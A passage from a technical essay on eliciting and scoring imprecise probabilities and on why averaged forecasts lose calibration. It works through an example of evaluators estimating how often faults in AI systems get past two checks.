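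The covariance of the two checks has the same problem. It is zero in both models but 0.04 in their average, so no score based on one fault at a time can reward an honest report of the covariance alone. A forecaster can get around this by reporting more. For example, a forecaster who reports both the mean and the expected square of a quantity can receive a proper score for each, and a reader can then calculate the variance. Similarly, a proper score can elicit all four probabilities for the two checks, which determine the covariance. But if the forecaster averages the models, the result still doesn't show that the checks are independent in each one.

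Ranges are even harder to score. Suppose an evaluator reports a probability of 0.01 to 0.25 for a double miss, and the penalty is the average of the Brier scores for the two ends. Reporting only the midpoint, 0.13, would lower the penalty by 0.0144 whether or not the double miss happens, so the evaluator gets a better score by hiding the uncertainty.

No formula solves this problem completely. In 2012 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. Roughly, each report on a single event leads to two possible penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. The pairs of penalties that no other pair beats form a curve, which has room for every single probability but not for every combination of a lower and an upper one. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general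 version of the theorem to argue that two views held by the philosopher James Joyce are incompatible: that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, and that they should often be imprecise.

### Ways round the theorem

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, attribute the impossibility to leaving out the person who will use the forecast. A forecaster with a range of distributions can't tell which report is best, because different distributions favor different reports. The user can settle this by saying how they will turn the range into a decision, for instance by averaging or assuming the worst.

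If the user announces one rule, the forecaster has a reason to be honest only about the parts of the range that matter to that rule. Someone who knows that the user will look only at the upper end can put anything at the lower end. Singh and colleagues therefore have the user announce how likely each of several rules is to be used, but not which one will be. For example, suppose the user will toss a coin to decide whether to apply the Brier score to the lower or the upper end. A forecaster who accepts the coin toss does best to report both ends, 0.01 and 0.25, honestly, since either might be scored. Singh and colleagues prove that a score randomized over suitable rules is strictly proper.

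However, the proof treats two sets as the same belief if they have the same convex hull. The list of two models and the same list with all their mixtures added would both count as honest reports of either belief. The score therefore can't reward an evaluator for truthfully stating that the checks are independent in every model.

In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) can recover a forecaster's set of distributions. They apply an ordinary strictly proper score to single numbers and ask which numbers the forecaster would be willing to submit. The answer depends on the forecaster's decision rule.

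| Decision rule | Forecasts the rule allows | Forecasts for a double miss, given the two models |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | The probabilities in the set | 0.01 or 0.25 |
| Maximality | Everything from the lowest to the highest | Any number from 0.01 to 0.25 |
| Γ-maximin | A single number that depends on the score | 0.25 under the Brier score |

0.13 is not E-admissible because it is not the best forecast in either model. Schervish and colleagues extend the method to joint distributions by combining the scores for many events, so in principle it could elicit each model's full distribution and thus the independence of the checks. But this relies on the forecaster's cooperation, because the score applies only to the one forecast submitted. The evaluator therefore has a reason to choose a forecast from the list but not to disclose the whole list.

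Γ-maximin does much worse. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who follows it reports whichever number in the range is closest to 0.5. The forecaster therefore reports 0.5 for both a range of 0.3 to 0.9 and a range of 0.45 to 0.55, and the user can't tell them apart.

A user who has the set can test it without a score by comparing it with recorded outcomes. The simplest test is whether the observed frequency lies in the reported range. Very wide ranges pass easily, and a range from 0 to 1 always passes, so the user should also check the width.

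The test's result also depends on whether it allows mixtures of the models. Suppose 130 of the next 1,000 faults get past both checks. Model 1 predicts about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3, and model 2 predicts about 250, with a standard deviation of about 14, so this count refutes both. But 13% is well within the range from 1% to 25%, and the equal mixture of the models predicts it exactly. A test that allows mixtures would therefore pass a set in which every model is wrong, so an evaluator who wants to check a per-model guarantee has to test the models one by one.

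### When averages are miscalibrated

Single probabilities are easier to score, but averaging them can ruin their calibration too. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose two evaluators each predict whether AI systems will fail an acceptance test. Each sees one of two unrelated clues, and each clue is equally likely to be good or bad.

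| Clues | Actual failure rate | First evaluator's forecast | Second evaluator's forecast | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Only the first bad | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Only the second bad | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Both good | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Both evaluators are calibrated. When the first sees a bad clue, the failure rate is 70%, halfway between 90% and 50%, as they forecast. The average forecast isn't calibrated, since 90% of the systems it rates at 70% fail. It is too low because two bad clues are stronger evidence than one, and averaging doesn't combine the evidence.

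Forecasters call a weighted average of distributions a linear pool. Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that a linear pool that gives weight to two different calibrated density forecasts is never calibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extends this to other kinds of forecast and shows that the pool is too spread out. For each forecast of a number, the paper uses the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the actual one. If a forecaster is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. The pool's probability is the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities. Averaging probabilities that aren't always equal reduces their variance, so the pool's variance is below 1/12. Actual values therefore land in the tails of the pooled distribution less often than its probabilities imply.

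Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, measures the fault for a family of scores that includes the Brier score. If the forecasters judge their own accuracy correctly on average, the pool's expected score is worse than its actual score by twice the forecasters' average disagreement. In the example, disagreement is the squared distance of each forecast from the average, which is 0.04 when the clues differ and 0 when they match, or 0.02 overall. The pool's expected Brier score, calculated from its own probabilities, is 0.23, but its actual score is 0.19, which is better than the 0.21 each evaluator gets alone. Pooling therefore improves the score here but makes calibration worse.

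In practice, forecasters are often overconfident, and Gneiting and Ranjan think the extra spread from averaging the forecasters' probabilities helps explain why pooling works so well. Averaging quantiles instead gives a less spread-out result, but Krüger proves that this can't keep the forecasts fully calibrated either.

Another remedy is to correct the pool afterwards. In the example, replacing 70% with 90% and 30% with 10% would be enough. In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, Wu and Griffin (2026) tested corrections that change over time on forecasts of nine exchange rates and US inflation. Calibration generally improved, and accuracy improved most clearly where the original forecasts had been badly calibrated. Such corrections require a long record of forecasts and outcomes, which an evaluator of a new AI system rarely has.

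These results don't show that Bayesian model averaging is miscalibrated. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecast combinations* that people sometimes use "forecast combination" and "model averaging" interchangeably, though the two have different aims. In Hora's setting, each forecaster is calibrated and has information the others lack, whereas the models in Bayesian averaging are rival hypotheses fitted to the same data, and at most one is true.

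Suppose a regulator oversees many AI systems, half of which follow model 1 and half model 2, and can't tell which is which. Across all of them, 13% of faults get past both checks, which equals the average of model 1's forecast of 1% and model 2's of 25%. Both models' forecasts are miscalibrated for this population, so Hora's theorem doesn't apply. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that a forecast is calibrated if it is the correct distribution of the outcome given the information used, and here the average is that distribution.

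This depends on the weights being correct and the model set including the true model. If 80% of the AI systems follow model 1, the share of double misses is 5.8%, and a forecast of 13% is more than double the actual share.

For a single AI system, an evaluator who kept forecasting 13% for every fault would be wrong under either model. One who updates the weights will soon do better. After ten faults without a double miss, the weight on model 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.94, and the forecast falls to 2.4%.
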